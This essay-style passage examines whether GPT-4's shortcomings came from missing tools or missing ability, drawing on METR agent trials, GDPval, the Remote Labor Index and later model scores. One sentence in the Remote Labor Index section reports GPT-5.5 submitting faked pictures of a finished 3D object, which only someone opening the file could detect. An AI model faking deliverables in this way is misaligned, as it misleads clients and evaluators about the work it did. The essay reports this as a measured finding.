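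The calculation assumes that the person recognises bad work. A newcomer often can't, and then saves time but makes more mistakes. The consultants finished the brand exercise 7 to 12 minutes sooner with GPT-4, but more of them recommended the wrong brand. They would have had to read the interviews closely to notice the mistake, and that was most of the work. A support worker can usually tell whether a suggested reply makes sense before sending it, and a customer whose problem remains will often write back. New workers could therefore gain from a fairly weak model even if they couldn't solve every problem themselves.

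The time saved also depends on how much of the job the model can do. GPT-4 could draft an answer to every question in the shoe exercise, so nearly the whole exercise went faster. If writing code takes 30 per cent of a programmer's week, a model that wrote perfect code instantly would save at most 30 per cent of the week.

A benchmark score is at best an estimate of *p*, the chance that the model's work is usable. It doesn't measure how long a particular person takes to do the task or check the result, or how much of the job consists of such tasks. A higher *p* is still valuable. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools rose around the releases of major new models, so better models probably do help the same programmers more. But in 2023, an employer who wanted to know whether GPT-4 would help the staff would have learned more from a week's trial, with someone checking the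 results, than from its SAT score.

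## Did GPT-4 lack tools or ability?

Aschenbrenner thought most of GPT-4's failures came from a lack of tools or access rather than a lack of ability. He said it had the "raw smarts" for a decent part of many people's jobs, but was like a smart employee who had arrived five minutes earlier. Such an employee is little use on the first morning but quite useful a month later. Aschenbrenner made this argument before Marcus and Kannegieter wrote, and it is still the best reply to them.

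If he was right, GPT-4's failures at using websites and completing long tasks are weak evidence about its intelligence. The high-school comparison could then be accurate for the model even if it overstated what the product could do.

### What the new employee was missing

| Missing piece | GPT-4 in 2024 | How Aschenbrenner expected developers to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Background and memory | A short prompt, and nothing kept for the long term | Much longer prompts, with the company's documents, messages and code |
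| Time to think | A few minutes of coherent thought | A little more training in planning and correcting mistakes |
| A computer | A web browser and a way to run some code | Models that use ordinary programs as a person would |

The first piece depends on the context window. GPT-3 could process about 2,000 tokens at once, and GPT-4 could process up to 32,000 at its release. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process more than a million, enough for several long manuals. Aschenbrenner's best example was Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. With a grammar and a dictionary in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person could.

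Aschenbrenner estimated that having a language model write out its steps before answering helped on math problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation. He suggested that if a model could make good use of 10,000 times as many tokens for this kind of thinking, the effect might equal 1,000 times as much training computation, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He based this ratio on a study of the board game Hex, in which about 16 times as much thinking made up for a tenfold cut in training. But a Hex program knows the rules exactly and can play out a move to see whether it wins. Someone choosing a supplier can't test the choice this way, so extra thinking may help much less at work.

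A computer is clearly a tool, but time to think is harder to classify. Anyone could let GPT-4 run for longer, but Aschenbrenner himself said that it then went off course or got stuck, so it lacked the skill to use the time. He pointed out that people rarely write down a month of thoughts about a project, so the internet has few examples for a model to learn from, and it would need a new kind of training. He expected a small amount to be enough. Even if he was right, GPT-4 still lacked an ability, like a student who needs a short course to learn how to plan a long project.

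### The same GPT-4 with better equipment

Testing Aschenbrenner's reply requires keeping the same model and changing only what surrounds it. METR (2024) came close to such a test. It ran three versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small web service, answering GAIA questions and making rough numerical estimates. One version was the base model, which had been trained only to predict text, and the other two had been trained further by OpenAI.

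| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Simple | 5% (± 2) |
| March 2023 release | Simple | about 20% (Aschenbrenner's figure) |
| June 2023 update | Simple | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 update | METR's best | 38% (± 6) |

Aschenbrenner cited these results as 5, 20 and nearly 40 per cent, and credited the rise from 20 to nearly 40 to training, tools and scaffolding together. METR's figures show the effect of training separately. OpenAI's training accounts for 25 of the 33 percentage points between the first row and the last. METR's tools and scaffolding account for the other 8, which could be due to chance.

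METR had put real effort into equipping the model. Its best agent had a browser, a file editor and a way to look at images. At each step it generated eight possible actions, and a second copy of the model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose one. So even the last gain came partly from training.

METR wanted to compare versions with the same base model, so it left out GPT-4 Turbo, a later model that probably had a different one. The first row is a less fair comparison because a base model continues its prompt, so it may respond to a task by writing another task, and METR spent only a day or two finding a prompt that worked better. Much of the rise from 5 per cent may therefore come from training the model to respond to instructions, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that the base model could do more than it showed. METR also chose some of the tasks because an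 agent using GPT-4 Turbo could sometimes do them, which may exaggerate the differences between versions.

More time didn't help. METR let its agents use 500,000 tokens on each task, and their success rates had levelled off by then. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, 500,000 tokens is about two working weeks of thinking. But METR's count included the text that an agent reread at every step, so the agents did far less thinking than that.

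Even with the best setup tested, GPT-4 failed 62 per cent of these tasks. METR couldn't try every technique and expected that more work would raise the score. On WebArena, a later scaffold more than doubled GPT-4's score, but the result was less than half the graduate students' score. Better setups helped GPT-4, sometimes a lot, but didn't bring it close to human performance.

Aschenbrenner's figures from SWE-bench appear to show a larger gain. GPT-4 alone fixed about 2 per cent of the software faults, and he wrote that Devin's scaffold raised this to between 14 and 23 per cent. Devin is a programming agent from the start-up Cognition, which had not said what model it ran on, so the results may come from different models. The 23 per cent also came from a separate trial in which Devin could see the tests used to mark its work. Aschenbrenner admitted that he didn't know how well Devin worked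 in practice.

He also noted that simple scaffolding let GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. METR could not use that method because it requires an agent to be able to submit several answers and get feedback on each. These repeated attempts may explain how the weaker model won.

A survey by Epoch AI, which Aschenbrenner also cited, found that techniques like these typically improved performance by the same amount as multiplying training computation by 5 to 30. That is 0.7 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, while his step from preschool to high school took 4.5 to 6. On his scale, such a technique typically provides between an eighth and a third of that step.

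### Why later models don't settle it

The agents of 2026 can use a computer and work for hours. Developers built them by training new models, often with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and giving tools to those models rather than to GPT-4. The agents' abilities therefore don't show that GPT-4 lacked only tools.

Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will finish the job about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will finish about 60 per cent of the time. Given these numbers, one can say either that the model could already do every step and training only made it reliable, or that a model which fails 999 times in 1,000 can't do the job and training taught it to.

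*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from Interconnects, a newsletter about how companies build models, favours the first description, treating later training as a way to draw out what a base model can already do. Its example is OLMoE, an open model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 while most of its original training stayed the same. This shows that later training can raise scores a great deal, but not that the model already had all the skill, because later training can also teach new things.

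A better experiment would apply the training methods of 2026 to GPT-4's base model in increasing amounts. Aschenbrenner would have been mostly right about the raw intelligence if a little training produced a competent agent, and wrong if it took as much training as a new model gets or never worked. Only OpenAI could run this experiment, because it controls the base model.

Whether GPT-4 lacked tools or ability would have made no difference to an employer in 2023, because nobody could yet buy the improved version. But it matters for forecasting AI progress. If a few changes that need little extra computation could bring out a lot of unused ability in each base model, progress could be faster than the growth in computation suggests.

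### Learning on the job

The comparison with a new employee works best for the employee's first five minutes on the job. Over the next month, the employee reads the company's documents, which a model can also do if they fit in its prompt. But the employee also learns by trial and error, while GPT-4 "does not learn from experience", according to OpenAI's report on the model.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Sutskever described his two students, argued in a 2025 essay that this is the main thing models lack. He wrote that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context and improve with practice. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When the first plays badly, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the second, who has never held a saxophone either. No student will ever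 play well, however good the notes become.

Aschenbrenner noted the same problem in a footnote. He wrote that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, but that models had no equivalent way to move what they learned from a prompt into their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, could translate Kalamang only while the grammar and dictionary were in its prompt. He treated the missing step as a research problem that companies would probably solve. But if a model can't do what makes a new employee useful after a month, it lacks an ability as well as time on the job.

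How much this matters depends on the job. METR's comparison of maintainers with contractors suggests that familiarity with a project can be worth more than general skill. When a job is much the same everywhere, there is less to learn, and a model may already know most of it from training.

By 2026, developers had partly made up for the lack of memory with notes. The scaffold saves facts, plans and past decisions in files, which the model can search later or see summarized in its prompt. The agents that worked for six days on a research question almost certainly depended on something like this, because few context windows could hold hundreds of experiments. Notes are also easier to inspect and correct than an employee's memory.

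But an agent also has to search its memory at the right time. Luna, the shop manager, could search its own memory but didn't look up its attendance policy until staff at Andon Labs told it to. Patel's objection also applies, because an agent can have notes on how to calm a customer without being good at it.

These shops also don't show whether an agent gets better with practice, because Andon Labs changed the models while the shops were running. A fair test would run the same model in the same job for six months, once with its notes and once with the notes erased every night.

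### Work by professionals

METR's 195 tasks were mostly exercises. Two tests from October 2025 use work that people get paid for, so they better show how much was still missing.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn their own work into tasks. The researchers chose occupations that people do mostly on a computer. The professionals had 14 years' experience on average. Each task has a request, usually with files, and the professional's finished work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The models did 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Those 220 had taken people about seven hours each on average.

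Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which, and took over an hour per comparison. When two experts judged the same pair, they agreed 71 per cent of the time. Some may have guessed which work was the model's. OpenAI's models' work contained a lot of dashes, for example, and Grok's occasionally included its name.

| Model | Share of tasks on which it matched or beat the professional | Change in an expert's time if they try the model first |
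|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | +15% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | −2% |
| o3 | 35.2% | −7% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | −11% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | not estimated |

GPT-4o is the closest model to GPT-4 in the test. The figures for OpenAI's models come from a cost analysis that counts only outright wins, while Claude's figure includes ties, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may be smaller than it looks. A rival's model came first, which makes it less likely that OpenAI designed the test to favour its own models.

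The last column assumes that an expert asks the model once, spends 109 minutes checking the result, and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. GPT-4o produced its work 327 times faster than the professionals, but an expert who used it this way would have lost time, because seven out of eight results would have needed redoing.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked new experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In about 29 per cent of ratings they judged it unfit for use, including about 3 per cent where the mistake would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Three per cent of GPT-5's losses is a little under 2 per cent of all its work, or about one task in 55, a rate few employers would accept from an employee.

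The researchers also ran a small experiment on unhobbling. They gave the same GPT-5 a long prompt about checking its work, which told it to turn each page into an image and look at it. Without the prompt, GPT-5 looked at its pages 15 per cent of the time, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. With the prompt, it looked 97 per cent of the time, and the squares disappeared. GPT-5 could clearly notice the squares but usually hadn't looked, as Aschenbrenner would have predicted. Yet the experts' preference for its work rose by only 5 percentage points.

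These scores don't show that GPT-4o is worse than a high-school student, because no students were given the tasks. A seventeen-year-old would probably lose nearly every comparison with a professional who had done the job for 14 years. GPT-4o may well have been better at this kind of work than a student on their first day. It is harder to say how the two would compare after the student had spent a summer in the office.

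### Whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), mostly by buying finished work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, product designs, floor plans, video games and data analysis. The work took people 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5, and the projects were worth about $144,000 in total.

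A model received the client's instructions and files and had to produce everything the client ordered. Three trained evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

The best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of the projects, GPT-5 passed 1.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 0.8 per cent. The researchers didn't test a GPT-4-level system, but one would almost certainly have scored close to zero. Nearly half of the agents' work was of poor quality, over a third was incomplete, and more than a sixth included damaged files. The failures included an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound, images, writing and collecting data from the web.

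The researchers also compared two scaffolds for GPT-5. One let it operate a computer with a screen, as Aschenbrenner had wanted, and the other let it type commands. GPT-5 scored 0.8 per cent with the screen and 1.7 per cent with typed commands. The difference is about two projects and may be luck, but there was no sign that using a computer like a person brought out much hidden ability.

Scores rose quickly after that. In July 2026 The Decoder reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1 for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 for Fable 5, probably because the count was different. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, American export controls interrupted the test after Fable 5 had tried 218 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6 per cent.

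Here too, the new models came with better equipment. As 新智元 describes it, a second agent now played a demanding client, opened the files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back for changes. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a powerful processor. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5 to 16 per cent came from the models. Comparing the three new models is more informative, because they had similar scaffolds. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8, although it also had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost more. With similar equipment, a better model still seems to have made a large difference.

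In the same update, automatic judges rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too highly, so they can't reliably replace paid human evaluators. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of the finished object, and only someone who opened the 3D model could tell.

### Why are the two results so far apart?

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Design, animation, video, architecture |
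| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Time per judgment | over an hour | about 11 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best model in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best model in July 2026 | no comparable figure | about 16% |

GPT-5 matched professionals on two-fifths of the tasks in GDPval but almost none of the projects in Mazeika and colleagues' test. Both tests compare its work with a paid professional's, so the difference probably comes more from the kind of work than from the standard. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, and the models' few successes on their own test included such work. Most of their projects instead require a model to see or hear what it has made. A model can check a report by rereading it, but it may be unable to play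 a game it has built or walk through a house it has drawn.

The time a task takes people does not always predict how hard it is for models. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But 新智元 reports that human time did not predict difficulty on the Remote Labor Index, although it does in programming. A freelancer may spend an hour on either a logo or a drawing of a machine part, but models are much better at the logo.

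The projects also have more parts, and one bad part can make the whole project fail. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another test of professional work, shows how large this effect can be. Gemini 4 Carbon leads its table with an average score of 77.4 per cent, but it passed only 45.9 per cent of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.1 per cent and passed 42.6 per cent.

Each test also left out some work for practical reasons. The Remote Labor Index has no back-end programming, which is work on the parts of a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it in a browser. Models are good at programming, so leaving it out probably lowered their scores. GDPval probably raised their scores by leaving out tasks that need a company's own software, unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues.

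The judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent on GDPval. Because almost all the work failed, the high agreement is weak evidence that the judges could recognise the few good results. Two judges who each rejected 97 per cent of the work at random would also agree 94 per cent of the time. However, the researchers checked every success again for one of their cost measures.

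There is no recent GDPval score to compare with Fable 5's 16 per cent. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 an Elo rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, more than 100 points above Fable 5. A 100-point lead means that judges should prefer the higher-rated model's work about 64 per cent of the time. The rating compares models with each other and doesn't measure how often either matches a professional.

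Neither test covers the new employee's first month. In both, the model receives a complete request and the necessary files, does the job once, and has no contact with the client. Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42 per cent of their length, so that GPT-5 had to work out for itself where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. It did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context, which is much of what a new employee learns in the first month.
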